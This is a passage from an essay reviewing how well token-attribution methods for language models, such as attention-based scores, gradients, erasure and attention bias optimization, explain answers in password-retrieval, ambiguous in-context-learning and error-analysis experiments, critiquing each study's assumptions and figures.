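Some of the paper's counts are inconsistent. The abstract mentions seven methods, but the introduction and conclusion mention six. A graph for Llama-2 shows all seven, while the table of results leaves out attention rollout. The shortest text is 500 tokens long in the description of the experiment and in the graph, but 100 in the discussion of the results, where the paper states that methods misplace over half of the score even at that length.

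### Why the hit ratio falls with length

A longer text lowers the hit ratio even if the map gets no worse at separating the message from the filler. Suppose the system prompt, message and question contain 100 tokens in total, which count as the relevant tokens. A map that scored every token equally would have a hit ratio of 20% on a 500-token prompt but only 2.5% on a 4,000-token prompt. A map that always gave the relevant tokens three times their equal share would fall from 60% to 7.5%. Its hit ratio would seem to collapse, although the relevant tokens would have the same advantage as before. The baseline of 7.5% at 1,000 tokens implies that the real prompts had about 75 relevant tokens.

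Dividing each hit ratio by the baseline for that length corrects for this. On Mistral-7B, AT2 rises from 2.8 times the baseline at 1,000 tokens to 7.8 times at 10,000. All the other methods in the table also rise, though gradient size rises only from 1.4 to 1.6 times. Every method rises on the Qwen model too. On Llama-2, AtMan rises from 2.7 times the baseline at 1,000 tokens to 5.1 times at 3,000, then drops to 2.3 times at 4,000. This drop looks like a real deterioration, and may be partly because 4,000 tokens is close to the longest text that the standard Llama-2 can process.

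Most of the colour is on the filler, which is still a problem for someone looking at the coloured text. But a low hit ratio doesn't mean the highest scores are in the wrong place. If each of 75 relevant tokens scores 4 and each of 3,925 filler tokens scores 1, the relevant tokens take the top 75 places, but the hit ratio is only 300/4,225, or 7.1%. No method in the table does better than that at 4,000 tokens.

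The ranking can also be useful when the shares look poor. Gradient size, for example, is one of the methods that give nearly equal scores in the password test. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues deleted the lowest-scoring tokens from long question-answering prompts. After they deleted half the tokens, Qwen3-14B answered 79.6% of the questions correctly when they used gradient size to choose the tokens and 45.5% when they chose without using the scores.

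But rankings also have problems with long texts. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, gave five models passages containing false facts, such as that the Welsh football club Newport County has its headquarters in Ankara. They kept only cases where the passage contradicted the answer the model gave from memory, so an answer of "Ankara" had to come from the passage. Some prompts contained two passages with different answers. None of the four methods tested always ranked the passage the model had used above the other, and the failures were concentrated in datasets with long passages. In those datasets, erasure and integrated gradients tended to rank the later passage higher, and two attention-based methods the earlier one. Swapping the passages did not remove these tendencies. This is better evidence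 of a defect than a falling hit ratio, because the methods rank both passages within the same prompt.

### Whether the filler is really irrelevant

Zhang and colleagues used an AT2 heat map of a 1,000-token prompt to see where the misplaced score went. Much of it fell on punctuation and common words such as "the", "is" and "of". They infer that attribution methods give high scores to tokens that are prominent in the attention pattern because of repetition or position, even when those tokens don't cause the output. This is plausible for AT2, which builds its scores from attention weights, since models give some tokens (called attention sinks) a lot of attention whatever the text is about. It is less obvious for gradients. One heat map can't establish it for every method, and the researchers did not change the highlighted words to see whether they contributed to the output.

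The test depends on the filler having no causal influence on the answer. The filler doesn't contain the password, but it could still change how likely the model is to output the password. Zhang and colleagues don't report removing or replacing the filler to see whether the probability of "Yin" changed.

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, ran this kind of check on a similar task. One sentence gives a four-digit secret code for something such as the river, and Liu compares the probability of the correct code with and without filler around that sentence. The filler consists of random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. On a small Qwen model, filler of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens typically lowered the probability by no more than 0.6%. Filler of up to 4,000 tokens had similarly little effect on three other models, but in a fifth, OLMo-2-1B, about 2,000 tokens cut the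 probability by roughly 43%. The assumption therefore needs checking for each model. Even if the total effect is zero, some filler words may raise the probability while others lower it by the same amount.

The assumption would be much less safe for tasks that need more than copying. In one experiment in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025), Llama-3.1-8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 exam problems word for word from prompts padded to 30,000 tokens, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%.

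Whether filler has an effect also depends on the intervention. When Liu hid the filler from the model's attention but kept every other word at its original position, accuracy at 32,000 tokens fell by 46 percentage points. Accuracy did not fall when the same filler was left visible. Liu attributes the drop to the long gaps that hiding the filler creates between positions, which did not occur in the model's training. Methods that mask tokens make a small change of the same type, so some of the score they give to filler could accurately measure the effect of masking.

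Punctuation may also play a larger role inside a model than a reader would expect. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) trained networks to reconstruct the preceding text from a model's internal values at a single token. This worked best at punctuation marks and words such as "the", and worst at nouns. Deleting punctuation from a long-text reasoning test lowered the accuracy of Llama-3-8B from 38.8% to 35.9%, and deleting common function words lowered it to 33.1%. The reconstruction shows that the information is present at those tokens, but not that the model uses it. The deletions also made the sentences harder to parse, which could itself have lowered accuracy.

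In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) intervened more directly. They trained three models to answer logic questions, then set the internal values at chosen tokens to zero, one layer at a time. In five of GPT-2's twelve layers, zeroing only the full stops and question marks ruined the answers, while zeroing all the other tokens left accuracy high. The same happened in one of 24 layers in a DeepSeek model and in no layer of Gemma, so highlighting a full stop could be correct for one model and wrong for another.

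Suppose a model collects the content of each sentence at its full stop and later retrieves the password from there. A map faithful to swaps of internal values would then highlight the full stop after "Yin", which the hit ratio counts as a hit. If the password also passed through later full stops, the map might highlight those too, and the hit ratio would count them as misses. Filler before the message should get no credit for carrying the password, because these models process text from left to right. A map faithful to swaps of words in the prompt should instead give "Yin" most of the score, wherever the model stores the password, because only replacing "Yin" gives the model another password to output.

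Activation patching could show whether a filler full stop's score is justified. The test would replace the model's internal values at the full stop with those from a run where the password is "Vin". If the answer shifted towards "Vin", those values would contain information about the password.

### Scoring tokens by raising attention to them

Zhang and colleagues propose attention bias optimization (ABO), a method that grew out of an experiment with contradictory passwords. They put three messages into one prompt, giving the password as "Yin", "Vin" and "Kin", and found that models tended to choose the first. They then raised the model's attention to the second message. As the attention bias increased from 1 to 2, the probability of "Vin" rose from about 14% to about 40%, the probability of "Yin" fell, and the answer changed to "Vin".

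ABO gives every token j in the prompt an adjustable number αⱼ, its bias, and adds it inside the formula for attention weights:

aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√m + αⱼ) / Σₖ exp(qᵢ·kₖ/√m + αₖ)

The same αⱼ applies in every layer and every attention head. A bias of 2 multiplies a token's term in the numerator by e², or about 7.4, so a token with 1% of the attention would get about 7% if nothing else changed. The model's parameters stay fixed, and every token stays in the prompt.

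The method then searches for biases that make the original answer more likely without raising too many of them. It does this by reducing

L(α) = −log p(answer | prompt, α) + λ Σⱼ σ(αⱼ)

where σ squeezes each bias into the range from 0 to 1 and λ, between 0.1 and 1, sets the strength of the penalty. The search starts from random biases. In each round, it runs the model, computes how L would change with each bias, and adjusts all of them slightly. It stops after 50 to 200 rounds, or earlier if the probability of the answer has settled. The final biases are the scores.

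On Llama-2, ABO has a hit ratio of 41.8% at 1,000 tokens, about twice that of AT2, and 18.8% at 4,000 tokens, about three times that of AT2. At 10,000 tokens it reaches 15.4% on both other models, so it still places about 85% of its score on the filler. The abstract gives the improvement as 10 to 30%, but the gain over the best existing method in each setting ranges from 7.5 to 25 percentage points.

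Zhang and colleagues describe the result as the minimal intervention needed, but the formula doesn't guarantee this. Adding the same number to every bias leaves the attention weights unchanged, because it cancels in the fraction. But the penalty gets smaller whenever all the biases fall together, so L has no minimum, and the scores depend partly on where the search starts and when it stops. The researchers acknowledge that results vary between runs, and they blame the irregular shape of the function that the method searches.

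### Whether a token that could change the answer was used

The paper calls ABO's scores "causal by construction", and changing attention is an intervention. But it shows what the model would do with more attention on a token than it had in the original run. In the contradictory prompt, the model's answer changed from "Yin" to "Vin" when the researchers raised its attention to the second message. This shows that the message could determine the answer, but not that the model had relied on it when it answered "Yin".

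In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues collected 50 mathematics problems that a model had got wrong by misreading or overlooking a word, such as "remaining" in "25% of the remaining" students. They chose the critical words by hand and raised the attention to them, and the model then solved 45 of the 50, although one of the printed examples has the same final answer, 605, before and after. They don't report a comparison in which they raised attention to other words. If their diagnosis is right, the answers changed because of words that the model had failed to use. It would then be a mistake to take a strong response to extra attention as evidence that the model used those words in its original computation.

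ABO avoids part of this problem because its target is the answer the model gave. When the model is already nearly certain of "Yin", extra attention can hardly make it more certain. The scores then differ mostly because the penalty pushes biases down, while the answer becomes less likely if attention to the message falls too far behind attention to the rest of the text. This comes closer to testing whether the model used a token. But a final score doesn't show whether a token got its score because more attention would help the answer or because less would hurt it.

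Blocking a route the model used in the original run gives more direct evidence. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) identified attention heads that copy words from a hidden sentence into the answer. Fewer than 5% of heads did this regularly. Disabling the 50 strongest copying heads reduced scores on the needle test to below 50% in all the models tested, whereas disabling 50 random heads lowered them much less. In one case, the hidden sentence said that the best thing to do in San Francisco was to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park, but the model without its copying heads recommended the Golden Gate Bridge. One of the models was a version of Llama-2-7B adapted to longer texts, so the Llama-2 model in the password test probably retrieves "Yin" in a similar way.

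Disabling a head affects everything it reads, so this doesn't show which words the answer came from. An experimenter could block the copying heads' access to the secret message alone and check that "Yin" disappears, then block their access to an equally long stretch of filler instead and check that "Yin" remains.

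## The one example that settles an ambiguous rule

In the password test, the model only had to find "Yin" in the prompt and copy it. Many prompts instead give a few worked examples, and the model has to infer the rule and apply it to a new case. This is called in-context learning, and the answer may not appear anywhere in the prompt. In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025) built tasks in which a single example settles which rule is correct, and tested whether attribution methods rank that example first.

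In one task, the model has to lengthen a string of letters:

| Input | Output if the rule is "add two" | Output if the rule is "double" |
|---|---|---|
| aa | aaaa | aaaa |
| hh | hhhh | hhhh |
| vvv | vvvvv | vvvvvv |
| i (the question) | iii | ii |

Adding two and doubling give the same result only for the number 2, so a prompt can contain any number of two-letter examples and still fit both rules. If the three-letter example is vvv → vvvvv, the rule is adding two and the answer is iii. If it is vvv → vvvvvv, the rule is doubling and the answer is ii.

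The decisive example may not settle the rule by itself. vvv → vvvvvv also fits a rule of adding three letters, which any two-letter example excludes. Removing just one two-letter example makes no difference because the others still exclude that rule, as with the two inputs of min(1, x₁ + x₂). Ye and colleagues therefore count how often the decisive example gets the highest score and how often it is in the top two. With ten examples in the prompt, a random ranking would give 10% and 20%.

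### The tasks and the scoring

Four other tasks have the same structure. In the verb-object task, given "like Oslo → True" and "love cats → False", the label could depend on the verb or on the type of object. Adding "like dogs → True" shows that it depends on the verb, so the answer for "love Rome" is False. Adding "like dogs → False" shows that it depends on the object, so the answer is True. In two similar True/False tasks, the label could depend on the tense of the verb or the first word of the sentence in one, and on the presence of an adjective or the use of title case in the other. In the position task, the model outputs either the letter at a fixed position or the letter that differs from the rest. A sixth task, associative recall, is unambiguous and only requires the model to look up the value paired with a word in the prompt.

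Ye and colleagues tested six models: Llama-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, Gemma-2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion, and Mistral-7B. They wrote 360 questions per task and used prompts with 10, 50 or 100 examples. In the ambiguous tasks, each rule is correct for half the questions. The decisive example can appear anywhere except first, because then the second example would reveal the rule. They fine-tuned each model on each task using different words, except for the largest Gemma model, which could already do associative recall. They graded the maps only for questions the model answered correctly.

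Most attribution methods score tokens, so Ye and colleagues add up the scores within each example. Using only the highest token score instead made little difference. For erasure, they hide the whole example from the model's attention at once. *DETAIL* scores whole examples by treating them like training data for a learning process inside the model and estimating their influence on the result.

The target score also differs from the one in the password test. Ye and colleagues use a contrastive score, the probability of the correct answer minus the probability of the answer the other rule gives. For the question "i", this is p(iii) − p(ii). An example that only teaches the output format should raise both probabilities by about the same amount, so most of its effect cancels.

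Ye and colleagues use this contrast for erasure, gradient times input and the gradient norm (which adds up the absolute slopes over a token's embedding), but not for integrated gradients. This makes the comparison slightly uneven, but it probably matters little, because a preprint of the paper reports very similar patterns without the contrast. The reason is simple for the True/False tasks. If the correct answer has probability p and the other has 1 − p, the contrast is 2p − 1, which doubles every gradient and leaves the ranking unchanged.

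Outside such tasks, there may be no obvious answer to use as the contrast. On four realistic benchmarks, *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) found good pairs of tokens to compare for only 17% to 41% of the models' failures.

### How well each method did

Erasure ranked the decisive example first most often overall, which isn't surprising, since the tasks are designed so that removing that example makes the rule unclear. Among the gradient-based methods, the gradient norm usually did best, especially on the top-two measure, and integrated gradients did worst on all six tasks. Every method did poorly on the three True/False tasks, and some often failed even at associative recall. Ye and colleagues show most of these results as bars without printed values. For the main experiment, they give exact figures only for erasure on the smallest Gemma model, where it ranked the decisive example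 first for 50% to 92% of questions, depending on the task.

They suggest that integrated gradients fails because of its path. The path runs from a baseline of zeros to the full prompt, so all the examples fade in together, and a half-faded prompt may not pose the same task. The gradients along the path would then describe a different computation. They didn't test this directly, but they did try a baseline of padding tokens, which did worse than zeros.

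Datta, Wang and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Integrated Gradients Provides Faithful Language Model Attributions for In-Context Learning*. They report that integrated gradients reliably captures the influence of individual examples and that later examples generally score higher. Both results may hold, because a method can track the influence of typical examples and still miss the one that settles an ambiguous rule.

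Among the simpler alternatives, attention weights generally did poorly. Picking the example whose text most resembles the question and its answer worked fairly well, but the gradient norm often worked better. Ye and colleagues also told the model the correct answer and asked which example had helped most. Larger models were better at this, particularly in associative recall and the position task, while the gradient-based methods tended to get worse as models grew.

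As prompts grew longer, the models became worse at naming the decisive example. Ye and colleagues say the gradient-based methods held steady or improved on the smallest Gemma model, but the correlations in their preprint are less favourable. For the gradient norm on that model, accuracy rose with the number of examples in three tasks and fell in the other three, though mostly by small amounts.

The position of the decisive example also affected how well the methods did. In the verb-object task, erasure and the gradient norm did better when the example came early. In associative recall, integrated gradients did better when it came late.

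In another test, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model wrote out its reasoning before answering the add-or-double questions. Ye and colleagues computed scores only for the final answer.

| Method | Decisive example first | In the top two | Share of the total score on the written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 10% | 20% | n/a |
| Erasure | 11.3% | 17.4% | 82.1% |
| Gradient norm | 12.4% | 37.6% | 35.4% |
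| Gradient × input | 14.9% | 29.8% | 23.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 8.9% | 22.7% | 42.9% |

Erasure falls to about chance here. The model's written reasoning may already state the rule before it answers, so hiding the example that revealed the rule would change little.

### Default rules

Ye and colleagues wanted to find out why erasure misses the decisive example so often, even without written reasoning. They removed that example and asked the smallest Gemma model the same questions. In the table, rule A is the one based on position, addition, the verb, the tense or the adjective, and rule B is the competing rule.

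| Task | Accuracy without the decisive example, rule A correct | The same, rule B correct | Erasure ranks the decisive example first | In the top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position or odd letter | 98.0% | 0.5% | 56.0% | 58.2% |
| Add or double | 34.5% | 65.5% | 92.2% | 93.1% |
| Verb or object | 100.0% | 0.0% | 50.3% | 56.1% |
| Tense or first word | 98.0% | 2.0% | 50.0% | 52.5% |
| Adjective or title case | 68.5% | 31.5% | 51.1% | 59.0% |

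In three of the tasks, the model has a strong default. For example, when the prompt doesn't settle whether to follow the verb or the object, the model always follows the verb. If the prompt contains "like dogs → True", hiding that example leaves the answer for "love Rome" at False, so the example's erasure score may be close to zero. If the prompt instead contains "like dogs → False", hiding it changes the answer from a correct True to an incorrect False, so the example's score is high.

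Suppose, as a rough approximation, that erasure always ranks the decisive example first when the default is wrong and ranks the examples at random when the default is right. It would then rank the decisive example first for 50% + ½ × 10% = 55% of the questions and in the top two for 60%. The measured rates on these three tasks are close to this, at 50% to 56% and 53% to 58%.

The adjective task doesn't fit this explanation as well. Its default is about as weak as in the add-or-double task, yet erasure finds the decisive example only 51% of the time, compared with 92% in the add-or-double task. Accuracy can't explain the difference because it doesn't measure how certain the model is. A model can choose rule A 68.5% of the time because it is undecided about every question, or because it is certain about each one but follows different rules for different wordings. Hiding the example would noticeably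 shift the undecided model's probabilities, but it would shift the certain model's only when the answer changed. Measuring the probabilities without the decisive example would show whether this is what happened.

Defaults also appear in models that nobody has tuned for these tasks. Si, Friedman and colleagues (*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, 2023) gave older GPT-3 models 16 examples that fitted two rules. In one case, every positive review was about a film and every negative review was about a restaurant. On new reviews where the rules disagreed, such as praise for a restaurant, the models strongly favored labeling by sentiment. Examples that fitted only the intended rule helped only partly. When that rule was less common, such as text length, these examples raised the instruction-tuned model's average accuracy from 30.5% to 51.6%.

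*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) finds a related failure with knowledge instead of rules. Existing methods fail when the prompt overlaps with what the model learned in training, and they are close to chance at telling the two sources apart. This overlap could also explain the low masking score for "France" in the opening example.

### Whether a correct answer shows that the model used the example

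Ye and colleagues count a map as wrong if the model answers correctly but the map doesn't rank the decisive example first (or, on the looser measure, in the top two). This assumes a correct answer depends on the decisive example. But each rule is correct for half the questions, so a model that always followed the verb would get half of them right while ignoring that example. Keeping only the correct answers would not remove these cases.

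High accuracy largely rules this out for the fine-tuned models as a group. Accuracy was at least 97% in 34 of the 36 combinations of model and task, and the lowest was 85.5%, for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on the position task. (One printed value, 100.5%, must be a mistake.) Only the decisive example shows which rule applies, so a model can't get far above 50% without responding to it. With no examples in the prompt, accuracy was mostly at or below chance, so the models hadn't simply learned the answers during fine-tuning.

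The assumption was much weaker in an earlier Japanese paper by the same researchers, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024), in *文脈内学習における文脈内事例の寄与度推定* (roughly, "Estimating the contribution of examples in in-context learning"). They gave Llama-2 models without fine-tuning three examples of the position task and removed one at a time:

| Accuracy with | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| All three examples | 66.2% | 65.7% |
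| The decisive one removed | 47.2% | 48.5% |
| Another one removed | 65.4% | 66.5% |

This removal check shows that the decisive example matters on average, but not that it produced each correct answer. If the 7B model inferred the rule for a share r of the questions and guessed between the two candidate answers for the rest, then r + (1 − r)/2 = 0.662. That makes r about 0.32, so roughly half of the model's correct answers would be lucky guesses.

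The gradient norm nevertheless ranked the decisive example first for more than 80% of the correct answers, compared with 33% by chance. If it had always ranked that example first when the model used it, and ranked the examples at random otherwise, it would have reached about 66% at most. This calculation is crude, because an example can influence an answer without settling it, but it suggests that the gradient norm sometimes highlights the decisive example even when the model was guessing. If so, a map can score well partly by highlighting the example the experimenter considers decisive, whether or not the model used it.

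The Japanese paper also gives a reason to be cautious about contrastive scores. It used logits instead of probabilities, so the contrast could change the ranking even with only two likely answers. On Llama-2-13B, the contrastive gradient norm ranked the first example highest for every question, wherever the decisive example was.

### Swapping the decisive example

Showing that a model copied a password requires different evidence from showing that it inferred a rule. In the password test, an experimenter can replace "Yin" and follow the new word through the network to the answer. In the ambiguous tasks, the decisive example changes what the model does with the question, but the model can't copy its answer from that example. In the printed True/False templates, the correct answer is even the opposite of the example's label.

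A model may use different parts to copy text and to encode the task. Wu and colleagues found attention heads that copy words from a long text. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared such heads with task-encoding heads across 12 models. By disabling heads, they found that learning from a few examples depends mainly on the task-encoding heads, especially in larger models.

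Information about the rule can also be spread over several examples. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism*, had LLaMA-7B label strings 0 if they were shorter than six characters and 1 otherwise. They copied the model's internal values at each example's answer into a prompt with random answers. For simple strings, accuracy reached 66%, compared with 78% for a normal prompt and 50% by chance. Transferring a single value from the end of the prompt gave only 57% to 61%. No single example settles the rule in this task, but the result suggests that a faithful map may not always have one peak.

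Changing the decisive example to fit the other rule would test its influence more directly than removing it. If only vvv → vvvvv is changed to vvv → vvvvvv, the answer should change from iii to ii. As a control, replacing hh → hhhh with kk → kkkk should leave the answer the same. In the verb-object task, the swap changes only the label of "like dogs", which is a single word. The high accuracy under both rules suggests that most answers would change as predicted, including those where erasing the example has no effect because the default was already correct. In those cases, the example can control the answer despite a low erasure score. Running the swap on every question would test the assumption that the model used the example.

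Even a successful swap wouldn't prove that the model inferred the intended rule. Fine-tuning on the True/False tasks could have taught it a shortcut, which is to find the odd example and give the opposite of its label. The swap would reverse the shortcut's answer too. Asking about "like Rome" could expose the shortcut. After "like dogs → True", the correct label is True under either rule, but the shortcut gives False.

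## Explaining a language model's mistakes and its longer answers

In the tests with ambiguous rules, the researchers graded a map only when the model had answered correctly. But developers usually turn to a map to understand and fix a model's mistakes. In an early example, *PIZZA* (Rumbelow, 2024) introduced a free tool from the interpretability company Leap Laboratories for mapping models such as ChatGPT, whose internal values outsiders can't see. The tool scores parts of the prompt by erasing or replacing them.

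### The mislabelled box

In Rumbelow's example, Mary puts an apple in a box labelled "pencils", and John comes into the room. GPT-3.5 had to say in one word what John thinks the box contains. John can see only the label, so the answer should be "pencils". GPT-3.5 got it wrong, presumably by answering "apple".

| Part of the prompt | Score of each token |
|---|---|
| "Mary puts an apple" | 0.32, 0.25, 0.15, 0.36 |
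| "in the box" | 0.18, 0.18, 0.08 |
| The sentence about the label (with "pencils" in three pieces), and "John" | 0.08 or 0.09 each |
| The rest of John's entrance and the start of the question | 0.03 each |
| "in the box?" | 0.30, 0.13, 0.15, 0.13 |
| "Answer in 1 word." | 0.14, 0.26, 0.27, 0.31, 0.16 |

Rumbelow concluded that the request for a one-word answer was "attributed more highly than the actual contents of the box". The scores support this only if they are added up across each phrase. "Apple" has the highest score in the map, 0.36, compared with 0.31 for "word". The four words of the request total 0.98, but longer phrases tend to have higher totals, and the sentence about Mary totals 1.52. The request and "an apple" both average about 0.25 per word. The request does score well above the label.

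Even the low score for "pencils" may not measure the effect of removing that word alone. The tool can first remove large chunks of text and then split only those whose removal has a large effect. "John" and nearly every token of the label sentence have the same score, 0.09, which suggests the tool never tested "pencils" on its own.

The target score also doesn't suit the question. If the model answered "apple", removing the label would probably not change that answer, whether the model had not processed the label at all or had processed it but failed to connect it with John's belief. A better target would be a contrastive score, the probability of "apple" minus that of "pencils".

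Rumbelow then changed the request for a one-word answer, and the model did better, which confirms that the answer is sensitive to the request. Rumbelow didn't try changing a low-scoring part of the prompt for comparison, so the improvement doesn't confirm that the map was reliable. The improvement also doesn't show that the request had made the model neglect the label. If the new wording allowed a longer answer, the model could work through the story first, which is a different computation from the one that failed.

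Models of that period were also unstable on such questions. Ullman (2023) found in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* that small changes to a story could turn a model's apparent success into failure, even though the story still required the same reasoning. A single improvement after one rewording is therefore weak evidence about the effect of any particular phrase. A better test would use many such stories, change the request in each, and make an equally large change to a low-scoring sentence as a control. Replacing "pencils" with "buttons" would show whether the label can affect the answer at all.

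### When the model's own words become input

A longer answer makes the target harder to define, because each word the model writes becomes part of the input for the next. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) argues that a score has no fixed meaning until someone has made five choices. One example is a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir".

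| Choice | Options when explaining "noir" |
|---|---|
| Score: which number to explain | The logit, the probability or its logarithm |
| Conditioning: what to hold fixed | Nothing, or the words "Le chien est" |
| Output: which part of the answer to explain | "noir" alone, or the whole French sentence |
| Process: how the model generates text | One token at a time, from left to right |
| Eligible features: what can receive a score | The prompt alone, or the prompt and the earlier French words |

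Integrated gradients gives most of the score to "Le chien est" when nothing is held fixed, because those words make an adjective likely to come next. Holding the French words fixed keeps them in the text at their actual values while the prompt changes from the baseline to its actual values. The French words then score zero, and the score concentrates on "black".

The two maps also distribute different totals. Suppose the logit of "noir" is 10 for the full text, 7 when only the English prompt is blanked out, and 1 when all the text is. The first map divides 9 points (10 − 1) among all the words, while the second divides 3 points (10 − 7) among the English words. Those 3 points are what the prompt adds when "Le chien est" is already there.

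Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for reading the first map as if it were the second. For example, suppose a model puts a false fact into a summary, and the map gives most of the score to the preceding words of the summary and little to the source document. The developer concludes that the document did not contribute to the error and starts adjusting how the model generates text. But the map only shows which words helped predict the next one. A map with the summary so far held fixed might highlight a misleading passage in the document, which would require a different fix.

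To measure how much score goes to a model's own words, Nguyen had the language model OLMoE answer 120 factual questions in at most 16 tokens each, then computed integrated gradients for the logit of each answer token. In absolute value, the answer's earlier tokens received 29% of the score on average, the question 25% and the system prompt 10%. The other 36% went to formatting tokens, much of it to the marker that begins every text, which is an attention sink. Without the formatting tokens, the model's own words would receive 45% and the question 39%.

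These figures measure how much of a map readers could misinterpret, not how often they do. They apply only to short answers. From the second token of an answer onward, a map divides attribution between the question and the answer's earlier words, which number in the hundreds by the end of a long essay.

Changing one choice at a time also reordered the scores within the prompt:

| Maps compared | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top five prompt tokens |
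|---|---|---|
| Earlier answer tokens eligible or held fixed | 0.63 | 56% |
| Logit or log-probability | 0.57 | 60% |
| Logit or probability | 0.62 | 54% |
| Log-probability or probability | 0.47 | 43% |

The choice in the last row between a probability p and its logarithm can affect the ranking from integrated gradients, even though the two always rise and fall together. It would not affect the ranking from a plain gradient. The slope of p is p times the slope of log p, so at any one input all the slopes change by the same factor. Integrated gradients averages slopes along a path on which p changes, so the two targets give different weights to different parts of the path.

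Some of the reordering may be numerical error. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. The selection can switch abruptly along the path, which makes the output jump by an amount that the slopes don't reflect. The scores should add up to the change in the logit, but on 60 of the questions they typically missed it by 56% with 20 steps along the path, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. Keeping the selection fixed reduced the gap to 17% with 200 steps. Recomputing a single map with different numbers of steps would show how much of the reordering comes from numerical error.

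The rankings still contained information, since deleting tokens in order of score lowered the target faster than deleting them in random order for 91% of the targets, although deletion tests have faults of their own. Nguyen also notes that the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues doesn't apply to integrated gradients on this model, because the theorem assumes completeness and the scores here don't add up as completeness requires. Failing to add up doesn't make the scores a better guide to how the model behaves near the input.

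### Tracing influence through earlier words

Holding "Le chien est" fixed hides the influence that the prompt has on "noir" through those three words, which the model wrote because the prompt asked for French. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) proposes a method called CAGE that traces such indirect influence back to the prompt.

An invented example shows how it works. A prompt states that Tom buys three boxes of four pens and then gives five pens away. The model writes "Tom has 12 pens" and then "He has 7 left". Suppose that the last sentence gets 70% of its direct influence from "Tom has 12 pens" and 30% from the sentence about giving pens away, and that "Tom has 12 pens" gets all of its influence from the sentence about the boxes. A map of direct influence on the prompt would give the boxes nothing. CAGE multiplies the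 shares along each route and adds up the routes, so the boxes get 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 and the sentence about giving pens away gets 0.3. If a matrix A holds all the direct shares, the totals over all routes are

A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹.

Walker and Ewetz tested this on maths word problems, to which they added irrelevant sentences. In one example, the usual map missed two sentences that the answer required, and CAGE found them all. Their coverage measure is the percentage of necessary sentences that score between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share. With erasure as the underlying method, CAGE raised coverage on Qwen3-4B from 19% to 44%. CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons, but its coverage with erasure was still below 50% on every model.

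The coverage measure assumes that a model relies about equally on every necessary sentence, which may favour a method that spreads the score across sentences. CAGE also replaces negative scores with zero, because they would make the totals unstable. This makes mistakes harder to investigate, because readers can no longer distinguish a word that should have counted against the wrong answer from one with no influence.

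Conversations in which a model looks things up and acts for a user create longer chains. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) describes an airline assistant that tells a customer that travel insurance will provide a full refund. The claim rests on a health reason that the customer gave five turns earlier and on a booking record from further back. A single map of the whole conversation gave its highest score to the preceding message, which confirmed the cancellation and contained nothing about insurance. The paper's tool maps the claim, then maps the earlier turns that the first map selected, and continues until it reaches messages that the model didn't write. This raised the share of original sources found from 11–38% to 82–94%.

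A tool can find the right sources without showing that the model used them. Tang and colleagues also tried a version that only compares how similar the texts are, without looking inside any model. On one dataset, the share of sources it found still rose from 40% to 77%, though it was poor at working out how the turns were connected. GPT-4.1 had written that dataset's assistant messages, and the maps came from smaller models reading the transcript. Language models also produced the reference answers, which Tang and colleagues say don't represent a model's internal causal graph. The tool could therefore help a reviewer find the record behind a claim, but these results can't show what GPT-4.1 relied on.

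### Scoring a wrong token against a right one

*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* applies the kind of target that the mislabelled box needed to failures on standard benchmarks. The researchers collected mistakes by two small Qwen3 models and looked for the first token at which each answer went wrong. Four language models proposed this token, and people checked the proposals. The researchers then looked for a right token to compare it with, usually among the model's ten likeliest alternatives. Substituting the right token had to put the answer back on a correct course. The target score is

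Δ = logit of the wrong token − logit of the right token,

and the researchers kept only cases where Δ was above 1, which means the model considered the wrong token at least 2.7 times as likely as the right one.

They distributed Δ over the prompt and the answer so far with AttnLRP, a version of relevance propagation with special rules for the attention layers of transformers. In practice it is a modified form of gradient times input, so a single backward pass scores every token. Tokens with positive scores favoured the wrong choice, and those with negative scores favoured the right one. Unlike basic relevance propagation, AttnLRP doesn't strictly preserve the total from layer to layer.

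The same procedure can show how relevance moves between positions inside the network. The researchers drew this as a graph with a node for each token position at each layer, and removed the weakest nodes and connections.

Most failures didn't qualify for analysis:

| Benchmark | Failures | Average input, in tokens | Qualified | Excluded for lack of a right token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 265 | 54 | 20.8% | 67.3% |
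| GAIA2 (agent tasks) | 300 | 12,374 | 17.0% | 68% |
| MATH | 91 | 116 | 40.7% | 37.7% |
| EvalPlus (coding) | 270 | 169 | 19.6% | 36.8% |

These shares amount to about 196 of 926 failures. In coding, the researchers also couldn't identify the first wrong token in 43% of cases. Requiring that one substitution fix the answer gives clean comparisons, but it selects mistakes that depend on a single choice, which are probably the easiest for a map to explain. A plan that was wrong from the start, or an error that built up over several steps, would rarely qualify.

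### How often the maps gave a clue

Two annotators judged whether each map made the reason for the failure apparent and, if it didn't, whether the graph did. The map alone was enough for most failures in instructions, agent tasks and coding. In mathematics, a substantial share of failures remained unexplained even with the graph. In one case, the model had to calculate 1.0175²⁰ and wrote "1.4" followed by the wrong digit. Neither the map nor the graph showed why.

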